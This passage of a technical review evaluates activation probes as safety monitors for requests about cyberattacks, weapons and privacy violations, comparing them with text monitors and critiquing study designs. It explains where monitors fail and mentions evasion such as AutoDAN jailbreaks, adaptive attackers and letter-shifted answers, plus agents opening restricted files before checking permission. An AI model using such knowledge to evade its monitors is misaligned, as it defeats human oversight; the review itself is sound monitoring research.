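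The thresholds carried over even less well. Their false-alarm rates were at most 1.2% on XSTest, but on the matched pairs they flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate requests. New thresholds chosen on some of the pairs and tested on others still had an average error rate of 23% to 33%. The harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a legitimate request on one topic often scored higher than a harmful request on another, so no single threshold worked for all topics.

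Changing how the probe was fitted mostly replaced false alarms with missed harmful requests. Logistic regression and two non-linear classifiers, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests, reduced false alarms on the matched pairs to 21% or less, but they also reduced the detection rate to between 20% and 67%.

More varied training data seem to help. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful dataset and Fomin on many, and both read the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message. Wang and colleagues' detection rate was 15% or 42% on AdvBench, depending on the training data, and 8% or 29% on HarmBench. Fomin's was 91% on AdvBench but only 43% on HarmBench. Fomin could also identify which dataset a request came from with 89% accuracy from the activations. Removing the directions that carried this information made detection slightly worse, so some of them evidently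 help to detect harm too.

### Layer, pooling and model size

Reading a different layer doesn't fix a poorly trained probe. Wang and colleagues' probes on Llama 3.1 8B detected 23% of AdvBench's harmful requests from the first layer, 32% from the middle layer and 42% from the last. Llorente-Saguer's way of combining tokens didn't prevent the failures on matched pairs either.

The reading position makes a larger difference, as expected from Mishra and colleagues' results. When Fomin moved the probe from the end of the user's message to the last token before the reply, detection on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65%. This may be because HarmBench contains direct requests that Llama refuses, so the later token reflects the refusal. On a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in emails, where an ordinary refusal is less likely, the same move lowered detection from 71% to 29%.

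In Mishra and colleagues' models, early-layer activations just before the reply were as independent of the model's decision as those at the last instruction token. The decision began to influence activations 40% to 50% of the way through the layers, which is also where Latent Guard began to outperform refusal. Mishra and colleagues found no layer at either position where Latent Guard was both independent of the decision and better than refusal. They tested only these two positions, so a probe that combines many tokens might do better.

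Probes don't reliably do better on larger models. Wang and colleagues' probes did worse on Llama 70B than on Llama 8B. In Fomin's tests, the AUROC on unseen datasets was lower for the two smallest models (0.829 at 2 billion parameters and 0.845 at 4 billion) but about the same for Llama 8B (0.912), Gemma 27B (0.920) and Llama 70B (0.910). Llorente-Saguer got good results on some of the smallest models in any of these studies, and the results stayed good up to 9 billion parameters in the one model family tested at larger sizes.

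### Training on the distinction itself

A probe can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic if its training data contain that distinction. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz trained linear and non-linear classifiers on some of the 70 matched pairs and tested them on the rest, with AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.995. The same classifiers scored between 0.930 and 0.982 on two other collections of pairs. The distinction was therefore readable from the activations, but the probe had not learned it from the AdvBench and Alpaca examples. However, language models had drafted all the pairs to similar specifications, and text classifiers trained on the pairs also did well, so these results may partly depend on wording that the collections share.

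Schwarz also trained probes without the matched pairs, on about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. One probe used a difference of means corrected for how the numbers in the activations vary together, much as logistic regression cancelled the effect of vocabulary in the six-request example. Its AUROC on the 70 pairs was between 0.945 and 0.974. With thresholds set in advance, this probe and a related one detected 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other collections of pairs, they detected fewer harmful requests (56% to 91%) and flagged fewer legitimate ones (5% to 14%).

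These probes are much better than those trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. But the data, the fitting method and the way of combining tokens all changed together, so it isn't clear which change helped most. The lowest of these false-alarm rates is still 5%, compared with the 1% at which Llorente-Saguer measured detection. A service where people often ask legitimate questions about dangerous topics would still flag many of those questions.

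## Help with cyberattacks and weapons

An administrator may ask a language model how to list every device on the office network, and someone planning a break-in may ask how to list the devices at the firm next door. The model could give both the same answer, because scanning a network works the same way whoever owns it. Researchers call knowledge that serves both defence and attack "dual-use". The topic and technical content of a dual-use request don't show whether it is harmful, so a monitor needs information about who owns the network and whether the owner agreed. A linear probe can use this information only if the model has already compared the asker with the owner, as with Ann and Ben's medical records, and no monitor can use it if the conversation never mentions the owner.

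Some security requests are much easier to judge than others. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, treat writing a software patch as always harmless, and releasing a worm or stealing passwords as always harmful. Dual-use techniques, such as network scanning and penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), are harmful only when the purpose is malicious. A probe that reads only topic would label the patch and the worm correctly, so a good score on a mix of these requests doesn't show that a probe can judge a network scan. Alfano and colleagues don't give separate results for dual-use techniques.

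### Short questions and very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Legitimate security questions look very similar to these requests, and ordinary coding requests look somewhat similar. Because coding requests are far more common, even a low false-alarm rate on them would affect many users. When choosing thresholds, Google therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions.

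The main probes read one middle layer and learned from 3,175 short prompts. Google then tested them on other kinds of prompts, including conversations that become malicious over several turns and attack requests placed before, after or inside large amounts of code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe that averages its scores across a prompt can miss a harmful request if the prompt is long. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and the harmless tokens around it each score −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 2, and a threshold of zero flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as with no harmful request. Using the highest score avoids this problem, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold,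 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts would cause a false alarm.

Google compared several ways of dealing with this:

- One linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. Another, trained in the same way, keeps a moving average in which each new token counts for half, and uses the highest value the average reaches.
- Google's non-linear attention probe weights the tokens across the whole prompt. The rolling version does this within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window.
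- AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs by having a language model rewrite them repeatedly, tried about 2,500 designs. It arrived on its own at designs that take maximums over tokens.

The table gives error rates in percent. It includes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor, prompted to judge each request.

| Monitor | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
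|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 11.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 16.8 | 75.4 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Attention | 10.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 29.3 | 1.3 |
| Rolling attention | 6.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 |
| AlphaEvolve | 5.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 32.1 | 4.8 |
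| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | 19.7 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 6.1 |

On short prompts, the averaging linear probe did nearly as well as the text monitor. It missed more attacks but raised fewer false alarms on security questions. The rolling attention probe made about 40% fewer errors of both kinds than the linear probe.

The linear probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks, mostly because it averaged over the whole prompt. A linear probe that used a moving average missed only 1.7%, while the non-linear attention probe, which also averages over the whole prompt, missed 87.9%. The harmful request was therefore still linearly readable in a very long prompt, though the moving-average probe also flagged 13.6% of the long harmless prompts.

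Conversations about security are harder for linear probes to classify. The moving-average probe flagged 95% of the conversations that turned malicious, but also 75% of those that stayed harmless, so it seems to have responded largely to the topic. The averaging probe flagged few harmless conversations but missed most of the malicious ones. The rolling attention probe flagged 74% of the malicious conversations and 11.5% of the harmless ones, a much better balance than either linear probe achieved at its threshold.

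Google's comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of non-linear probes. On a set of public classification tasks, its linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression in earlier work on the same tasks reached about 0.95. Google attributes the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. The best attention probe had a median of about 0.98, which still beat the logistic regression, but by far less than it beat Google's linear probe.

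The tests of dual use were also small. Nearly all the percentages in the first two columns are consistent with a set of 149 questions and a set of 61 conversations, so the gap between 11.4% and 6.7% is a difference of seven questions. Google compared its probes with language models but not with word counts. Security experts wrote or selected the harmless questions to resemble attacks but didn't match them to individual attacks, so differences in phrasing could still help a probe.

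### Better data or a better design

Training on long prompts also reduced the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling attention and AlphaEvolve probes achieved similar results when trained only on short prompts.

Improving the probe's design helped less with multi-turn attacks. The training data contained only 41 such attacks, and every non-linear probe in the table missed at least a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test. Google concludes that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

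Alfano and colleagues measured the effect of varied data more directly with their own probe, which the next part describes. They trained one version on about 325,000 examples from their own automated attacks, and another on a similar number from those attacks, deployed systems and outside vendors. They scored both with a partial AUROC, which counts only thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless examples and is rescaled so that random guessing gives 0.5. Training on the mixed data raised the score on deployment and vendor data from 0.698 to 0.836, and lowered it on the automated attacks only from 0.937 to 0.930.

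Changes within the automated attacks mattered much less. For example, training on simulated tools and testing on real ones lowered performance by about 0.012. A developer who tests a probe only on new variations of their own synthetic data could therefore wrongly conclude that it generalises well to real users.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Google also paired its rolling attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. The pair had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, even at about one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The error was lowest when Flash classified about 8% of prompts, and rose when it classified more. This suggests that the probe was more reliable than Flash on the prompts it scored very low or very high.

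The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so almost all of the pair's cost comes from Flash. Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model, gave worse results at every cost. The error ranges for most settings overlap, and Google found the best settings on the test data, so the exact 8% figure may not hold elsewhere. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

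### Labels for parts of a session

Many cyberattacks now involve AI agents, which run commands and read the results over a long session. A harmful session can contain many harmless parts, such as a refusal or an unrelated bug fix. If a probe gives the whole session a single label, an operator can't tell from that label which step to block.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI trained their Iris Cyber Probe on labels for separate chunks of each session. A language model first divided each session into chunks containing one request, action or explanation. It then judged each chunk by working through a fixed set of policy questions, using only the conversation up to that point. If an answer was uncertain, it moved on to more specific questions or followed both possible answers. It labelled the chunk only if every path led to the same verdict. This produced 1,041,072 training chunks from 52,387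 sessions, with 22% of the chunks labelled harmful.

Training the same kind of probe on chunk labels instead of one label per session raised its partial AUROC from 0.641 to 0.900 for harmful requests and from 0.614 to 0.863 for harmful assistance by the model. With session labels, a refusal in a harmful session counts as a harmful example, so training does little to teach the probe to tell refusals from harmful assistance. Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a whole session contained harm, at 0.958 against 0.947 for chunk labels.

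Training and testing both exclude chunks without a label. This could have made the test easier by removing ambiguous cases, but only 99 of about 117,000 requests and pieces of assistance in the test data had no label, so excluding them hardly affects the scores. But people often don't mention whether they have permission, so probably more than one chunk in a thousand was ambiguous. The language model probably gave definite labels to many borderline cases, and a probe that reproduces those labels reproduces one model's interpretation of the policy.

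### A probe with a memory

The Iris probe is non-linear and combines information across tokens. It runs on Beam, Reflection AI's own language model. At each token, the probe takes the 5,120 activations entering one layer, reduces them to 64 numbers with a non-linear step, and uses those to update a memory of 128 numbers. It has about 350,000 parameters, roughly 68 times as many as a linear probe on the same layer.

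The memory is a minGRU, a simple recurrent network. Each entry changes by the rule

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate

where the probe computes both z, which lies between 0 and 1, and the candidate from the current token. Suppose one entry records whether the servers in question belong to someone else. At the words that reveal this, z is 0.9 and the candidate is 1, so the entry goes from 0 to 0.9. Over the next 100 tokens, z is 0.001 and the candidate is 0, so the entry falls only to about 0.81. When the user then asks for a scan, the probe can still take the ownership into account. Google's moving average has no such choice about what to keep, and after ten tokens an earlier score counts for less than 0.1% of its original weight.

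Beam's own attention also carries earlier information to later tokens, which is why a probe without a memory can work. But Beam learned to do this to produce text, so it may not carry forward everything required to monitor for harm.

Alfano and colleagues compared the Iris probe with several other designs and with text monitors. They set each threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in separate validation data. These are some of the results on 6,282 test sessions:

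| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Partial AUROC, chunks | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (learned memory) | 93.1% | 10.8% | 0.884 | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Full attention to earlier tokens | 95.5% | 16.0% | 0.871 | 94.8% | 5.7% |
| Weighted average of all tokens so far | 88.4% | 16.7% | 0.786 | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Non-linear, no memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 0.835 | 92.7% | 5.3% |
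| Kimi K3 (text monitor) | 72.7% | 7.2% | 0.781 | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The memory clearly helps to locate harm. Two other designs that combine information across tokens, not shown in the table, had partial AUROCs of 0.875 and 0.878, so the benefit isn't specific to the minGRU. A weighted average of everything so far did worse than no memory at all, probably because a harmful request early in the session keeps raising the score during later harmless steps.

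Two further results fit this explanation. Probes with and without a memory performed about equally when trained on only 10,000 chunks, so using the memory well seems to take a lot of data. The two also had almost identical partial AUROCs (0.867 and 0.866) on a separate test of single requests, which have no earlier conversation to remember.

These results don't measure how much a linear probe would miss, because Alfano and colleagues did not train one. Even their probe without a memory is non-linear. A linear probe would probably catch fewer harmful chunks than the 83.3% in the table, since the non-linear probe can approximate any weighted sum and can also compute other functions. But the difference could be small. Google's results are better evidence of its size, although Google's linear probes were weakly trained.

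The advantage of memory nearly disappears for whole sessions. Monitors with memory caught 94.1% of harmful sessions, compared with 92.7% for those without it. A harmful session in the test data had about nine harmful chunks on average, and a monitor only had to catch one of them. An operator who reviews accounts after the fact would therefore gain little from memory at this threshold. The gap was somewhat larger, at 80.2% against 75.7%, when thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless sessions.

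### How much better than a text monitor

The Iris probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caught 72.7%. Part of this gap comes from the thresholds, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. The probe's partial AUROC, which compares the two over the same range of false-alarm rates, is still much higher.

Most of the harmless chunks that the probe flagged were in harmful sessions. It flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of those in sessions with no harm. The researchers looked at some of these false alarms and found that many of the chunks did seem harmful, so some of the labels were probably wrong. The memory may also keep the score high after the harm has ended. An operator who wants to block only the harmful step would need to know how many of the false alarms come from wrong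 labels and how many from the memory.

The larger problem with the comparison is that only the probe was trained for the task. It learned from over a million labels produced by the same process as the test labels. Kimi K3 had the policy in its prompt but no training examples, and judged each chunk in a single call with little reasoning. So the result shows that a trained probe can reproduce these labels better than an untrained text monitor, but not that activations are more informative than text. A fairer comparison would use a language model trained on the same labels.

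Reflection AI also has a stake in the result. It developed the monitored model, the probe, the labelling process and many of the test sessions, and it benefits if customers believe that Beam is safe to deploy. Tests from outside the company are therefore especially useful, and on these the probe's lead was smaller or absent:

- On CyberSecEval, a set of single requests from Meta, the probe had the highest AUROC at 0.962, against 0.948 for Kimi K3. But all three text monitors in the study had higher partial AUROCs, between 0.877 and 0.893, compared with the probe's 0.867. The harmful and harmless requests also come from different parts of CyberSecEval, so monitors may be able to use differences in style.
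- On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and the text monitors flagged at most 0.09%. The text monitors judged whole sessions at once, while the probe had a chance to raise a false alarm at every token.
- On recorded attacks by the security company Gray Swan, 8.27% of attempts had succeeded against Beam. The probe would have left 0.56% both successful and unflagged. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, however, so someone who could adapt to it might do better.

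The probe slows Beam only slightly. With 64 simultaneous users, Reflection AI measured a 0.6% loss in output speed when the probe had its own GPU and 4.8% when it shared one with Beam. Alfano and colleagues published instructions for adding the probe to two common systems for running language models. They note that Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, described a similar integration for its own cyber monitors on Kimi K3 in October 2026 but did not release it openly.

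### Chemical and biological weapons

Questions in biology and chemistry can also be dual-use. A student, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may all ask how a pathogen spreads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests probes on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the Iris probe, Anthropic's main probe is strictly linear at each token. For each token, it joins the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and computes a single weighted sum. It then smooths these sums over neighbouring tokens.

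Anthropic had only one label for each exchange between a user and the model, but wanted a probe that could stop a reply partway through. This creates a problem in training. If two conversations begin identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Anthropic instead weights the training error at each position by

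weight at t = exp(score at t) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

where the scores are the smoothed values before the sigmoid. Take a harmful exchange with scores of −3, −3 and 4 at three positions. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the probe pays almost no penalty for treating the beginning as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the most alarming position, so a single confident false alarm is expensive. Alfano and colleagues use a version of this rule within each chunk.

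Anthropic tested the linear probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain weapons information, and compared it with two language models it had trained as text monitors. At the thresholds used, each monitor flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attempts. The smaller language model missed more, and the larger one, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed slightly fewer. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

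This is the best result for a linear probe on any dangerous subject in this section, and the comparison with text monitors is fairer than Reflection AI's because Anthropic trained those monitors on similar data. But the result is weak evidence about dual use, because few WildChat conversations are likely to involve detailed questions about pathogens or toxic chemicals. A probe that flagged every such question could stay within the 0.1% limit and still catch most of the attacks. Anthropic also found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text monitors did, as we would expect if it relied more on topic. The paper gives no figure for this, so we can't tell how large the problem is for scientists.

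The probe is still useful because it makes different mistakes from a text monitor. Its scores correlated less with Haiku 4.5's scores than the two text monitors' scores did with each other, and averaging the probe's scores with Haiku's worked better than using either alone. The probe also takes very little computation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, Anthropic estimates that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small text monitor with 4 billion parameters.

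In the system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the linear probe therefore checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to Haiku. The final score combines the two, with slightly more weight on the probe. Anthropic compared it with its earlier systems, measuring compute relative to an older pair of text monitors:

| System | Compute | Real traffic refused | Serious failures found in testing |
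|---|---|---|---|
| One text monitor on everything | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small text monitor, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Linear probe, then a text monitor | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The roughly 40-fold saving in compute over a single text monitor is well established, but the improvement in robustness is not. At the failure rate of the two text monitors, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 serious failures, so finding only one could easily be due to chance.

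During a month of real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the text monitor, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those the probe flagged. Anthropic could set the probe's threshold this low because a false alarm at that stage uses some computation but doesn't block the user. If the probe alone decided what to refuse at the same threshold, the system would refuse 5.5% of all exchanges, many of them presumably about ordinary science.

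*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes cyberattacks as the harder of the two domains. This is plausible, since coding is one of the most common uses of language models and detailed questions about weapons are rare. But Anthropic's probe reads every layer and the model's replies, while Google's reads one layer and only the user's prompts. Neither company tested its probe on the other's task, so Anthropic's better results may be partly due to the extra information rather than the subject.

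## Privacy violations that depend on who is asking

Nearly every personal fact is appropriate to share with someone, so most privacy questions depend on relationships, much as whether a network scan is an attack depends on who owns the network. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, therefore ties privacy to the norms of each social context. Her theory of contextual integrity requires a disclosure to be appropriate to its context and to follow that context's norms about passing information on. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary.

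Researchers who apply the theory to language models usually describe a disclosure by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information is shared, such as in confidence or with consent. Changing a single feature can turn a proper disclosure into a violation.

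### One sentence, two recipients

Suppose Maria's AI assistant holds all her records. She has broken her wrist, so she is seeing a doctor and claiming lost earnings from an insurer.

| What the assistant discloses | To her doctor | To her insurer |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria was treated for depression in 2019." | Proper | Violation |
| "Maria earns £3,000 a month." | Violation | Proper |

A list of sensitive words that includes "depression" flags the first sentence for both recipients, and a list without it allows the sentence for both. Either way, one decision is wrong. A better classifier that sees only the sentence would have the same problem, because the sentence is identical in both cases.

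Giving a linear probe the recipient as well as the information helps with some norms but not others. Suppose two numbers describe each disclosure. The first is 1 for the insurer and 0 for the doctor, and the second is 1 for the depression and 0 for the salary. If the doctor could know everything, the only violation would be telling the insurer about the depression, (1, 1), and a probe could find it by checking whether the numbers sum to more than 1.5. But under the norms in the table, telling the doctor the salary, (0, 0), is also a violation, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) are proper. This is the same pattern as Ann and Ben's medical records, so no weights can separate the violations from the proper disclosures unless the model has already compared the recipient with the information.

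Detecting personal data of any kind is simpler because only the type of information matters. Goodfire built probes for this, and the online retailer Rakuten has deployed them. Probing a language model scored 96%, while asking the same model to judge the text scored 51%. Such a probe would be useful for removing names and addresses from a log, but it can't tell whether the person asking is Maria's doctor or her insurer.

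### NeuroFilter

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, trained linear probes to catch requests that try to extract private information from an AI agent. They labeled the requests using a rule that states which of a person's attributes the agent may disclose to someone in a given role. A request is malicious if it seeks an attribute that the rule forbids for that role.

Two of the test scenarios come from CMPL, a privacy benchmark. In the insurance scenario, the AI agent talks to an insurance agent who is evaluating a patient's claim. The AI agent may disclose only the patient's name, age, gender, policy details, current conditions and most recent hospital visit. In the scheduling scenario, it talks to an interviewer and may disclose only free time slots. A third set of tests uses 493 short scenarios from PrivacyLens, another privacy benchmark.

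For the CMPL scenarios, Das and Fioretto produced ten malicious prompts per forbidden attribute with AutoDAN, an algorithm that improves jailbreaks by repeatedly recombining and rewriting them. A language model wrote the PrivacyLens prompts. They then combined every prompt with every personal profile or scenario:

| Test set | Malicious prompts | Harmless prompts | Profiles or scenarios | Combinations |
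|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMPL Insurance | 40 | 40 | 200 | 16,000 |
| CMPL Scheduling | 100 | 100 | 200 | 40,000 |
| PrivacyLens | 100 | 100 | 493 | 98,600 |

They fitted a separate probe at each layer of GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy was 100% on all three test sets at all but a few layers.

A general harm probe did much worse. Das and Fioretto trained one on 2,000 jailbreaks and 2,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, then applied it to the insurance requests on GPT-OSS 20B. In the paper's October revision, its accuracy was at most 65% at every layer. An earlier version gives a limit of 85%, except at one early layer. At many later layers, the probe did no better than guessing. This isn't surprising, since a question about a patient's previous hospital visit has little in common with the requests in WildJailbreak. A badly placed threshold could explain some of the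 failure, but the average scores of malicious and harmless requests were also very close, so the probe probably ranked them poorly too.

Das and Fioretto also compared their probes with Llama Guard 4 and two other defences in the insurance scenario. One is a probe based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features. The other uses "firewalls", additional language models that filter the agent's inputs and outputs.

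| Setting | Monitor | Malicious cases missed | Harmless cases flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Sparse autoencoder probe | 0% | 0.96% |
| Single requests | Llama Guard 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Single requests | NeuroFilter | 0% | 0% |
| Conversations | Language model firewalls | 5% | 100% |
| Conversations | Llama Guard 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Conversations | NeuroFilter | 0% | 0% |

Llama Guard labelled every request safe, even with the privacy rule in its prompt. It learned its category for privacy violations from general examples and evidently can't adapt it to a new rule. The firewalls blocked every harmless task because they removed details that the insurance agent was entitled to know.

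As in Reflection AI's comparison with Kimi K3, only the probes had training examples for the task. Das and Fioretto report no text classifier trained on the same prompts, so their result doesn't show that activations are better than text for judging privacy. They also show that the probes still work when the attacker tells the agent to disguise its answer by shifting every letter three places. This disguise would defeat a filter that searches the answer for private details, but a text classifier could still classify the request.

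### Forty malicious prompts

The 16,000 insurance examples contain only 80 different prompts, and each prompt has the same label regardless of the profile it is paired with. The profiles therefore add variety but no information about the label, so a classifier that uses only the prompt could label every example correctly.

Das and Fioretto ensured that no combination of prompt and profile appeared in both the training and test data, but the same prompt could still appear in both with different profiles. If they split the combinations at random, the chance of all 200 copies of a given prompt ending up in the same set is about 1 in 10³¹. A probe could then score 100% by identifying prompts from its training data.

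*NeuroFilter* doesn't include a control task, which would show how much this matters. The task would give each of the 80 prompts a random label, and it would work here because each prompt recurs 200 times. Qwen 2.5 32B has 5,120 numbers per token, and a linear probe with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of 80 distinct points. The probe would probably score close to 100% on the random labels too, so its selectivity would be close to zero.

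PrivacyLens is better in this respect, because Das and Fioretto generated separate prompts for training and testing. The probes must have learned something that the two sets of prompts share. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all of them, in styles such as commands, role-play and filling in blanks, so the probes may have learned how Gemini writes malicious prompts. Each malicious prompt also stays malicious in all 493 scenarios, so we can't tell from this data whether the probes take the scenario into account.

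The CMPL prompts may also contain a stylistic cue. AutoDAN produced the malicious prompts, and the paper doesn't describe using it on the harmless ones. The results by layer are consistent with such a cue. On GPT-OSS 20B, the insurance probes were perfect after the first one or two layers, where activations identify words well but the model has done little of the computation needed to determine who is allowed to know what.

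### The role never changes

All the insurance requests come from an insurance agent, and all the scheduling requests come from an interviewer. Because the role is the same for every request of a given type, the rule about roles and attributes reduces to a list of forbidden attributes. A probe can succeed by detecting which attribute a request asks for, without using the role.

Das and Fioretto's results suggest that this would be enough. They trained a separate probe for each forbidden attribute, using prompts that asked for it and general prompts that didn't, and added the probes together. In the revised paper, the combined probe reached 98.18% accuracy in the insurance scenario. They present this as a way to build privacy probes from reusable parts, and it may be a good one. But it also means that a probe can get nearly everything right just by detecting whether a request mentions a forbidden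 attribute. The same probe would flag Maria's doctor for asking about her depression.

A direct test would keep the prompts and profiles the same, replace the insurance agent with the patient's doctor, and change the labels to match. If the scores stayed the same, the probe would be reading the attribute. Das and Fioretto report no test that changes only the role.

One proposal is to handle roles outside the probe. A hospital's agent has different norms for doctors and insurers, so the developer would send each conversation to the probe for that user's role. This makes sense when a login system already establishes who is asking. The login system, rather than the probe, then handles the contextual part of the problem. The probe needs to read only the attribute, which is much more likely to be linearly readable than a judgment about the whole situation.

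### Changing the recipient

*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) came closer to testing context. Its 500 matched pairs keep the person and the information the same but change the recipient and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared). In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression diagnosis with a specialist to plan treatment in one version and with friends at a dinner party in the other. In each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe at the best layer perfectly separated proper from improper disclosures.

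A text baseline might also do well on these pairs, since phrases such as "dinner party" and "casual conversation" reveal the answer. Better evidence comes from CONFAIDE, an existing benchmark of situations where someone might share private information. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on it without having trained on it. The AUROC was 0.56 in the early layers and rose steadily with depth, as we would expect if the model had to combine several pieces of context. The insurance probes in *NeuroFilter* don't show this pattern.

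The probe also had an advantage that a monitor wouldn't normally have. Each prompt asked the model whether the practice was acceptable from a privacy standpoint, and the probe read the activations at the last token before the answer. It was therefore reading a judgment that the prompt had asked for, and a model might not make that judgment when it is replying to an insurer.

Wang and colleagues' linear probe uses a single direction and reached an AUROC of 0.84 on CONFAIDE. They nevertheless conclude that privacy isn't a single direction, because another single-direction method reached only 0.43. That low score probably comes from how the method chooses its direction. It subtracts the improper activation from the proper one in each pair, subtracts the average difference from each result, and finds the direction in which the remainders vary most. If two pairs have differences of (2, 1) and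 (2, −1), their average, (2, 0), is the direction that separates proper from improper. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the method picks a direction at right angles to the useful one.

Another experiment varied only the recipient. The person asking a coworker about Jordan's health could be a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. A classifier identified the recipient from the activations almost perfectly, and the directions it used carried almost no information about the transmission principle or the type of information. But the labels in this experiment are the recipients, which the text names. In the example printed in the paper, Jordan has also given permission, so telling any of the five could be proper. The result shows that a linear probe can read who is asking, which is necessary but not sufficient for judging the disclosure.

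*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) takes the same approach to technical roles. It trains probes on identical text marked as coming from the system, the user or a tool, so they can't rely on topic. This scheme would label both an insurer and a doctor as "users". No study described here has applied the method to social roles with labels for whether the disclosure was proper.

### When the deciding fact is elsewhere

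*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) provides the kind of data such a study would need. It tests AI agents inside simulated companies, with two versions of each task. In one pair, an employee asks the agent to pay a new recipient. The company's records show that someone has verified the recipient in one version but not in the other. In 98 of the 100 tasks, everything the agent sees at the start, including the request, is the same in both versions.

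A probe that reads only the request must therefore give both versions the same score. A probe can tell them apart only after the agent has looked up the record that distinguishes them. By then the agent may already have committed a violation, because some tasks forbid opening a confidential file before checking permission. Such premature reading accounted for 78.3% of the violations.

Zhao and Lin measured the agents' behaviour and didn't test probes. The best of 11 model configurations handled both versions correctly in only 59.8% of tasks. In a separate set of 12 tasks with restricted files, telling the agents which checks to make raised success rates from 31–86% to at least 97%. The agents could apply the rules but often didn't check them unless told to. If an agent hasn't judged whether access is allowed, a probe can't read that judgment, but it might still detect that the agent is about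 to open a restricted file without checking.

### Harm spread over several turns

A user can also extract private information through a series of questions that each seem harmless. An insurer might ask about a patient's current medication, then about when the patient started it, and then about the reason. Das and Fioretto found that probes trained on single requests didn't work on such conversations, so they trained new ones on how the activation changes between turns:

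change at turn t = h(t) − h(t − 1)

drift after turn t = sum of w·(change) over turns 1 to t

Here h(t) is the activation after the model has read the conversation up to turn t. The monitor flags the conversation if the drift exceeds a threshold.

The sum is simpler than it looks. Suppose w·h is 1 before the first turn and then 3, 6 and 2 after the next three. The changes are 2, 3 and −4, and the drift is 2, 5 and 1. In each case this is just the current value minus the starting value of 1, because everything in between cancels:

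drift after turn t = w·h(t) − w·h(0)

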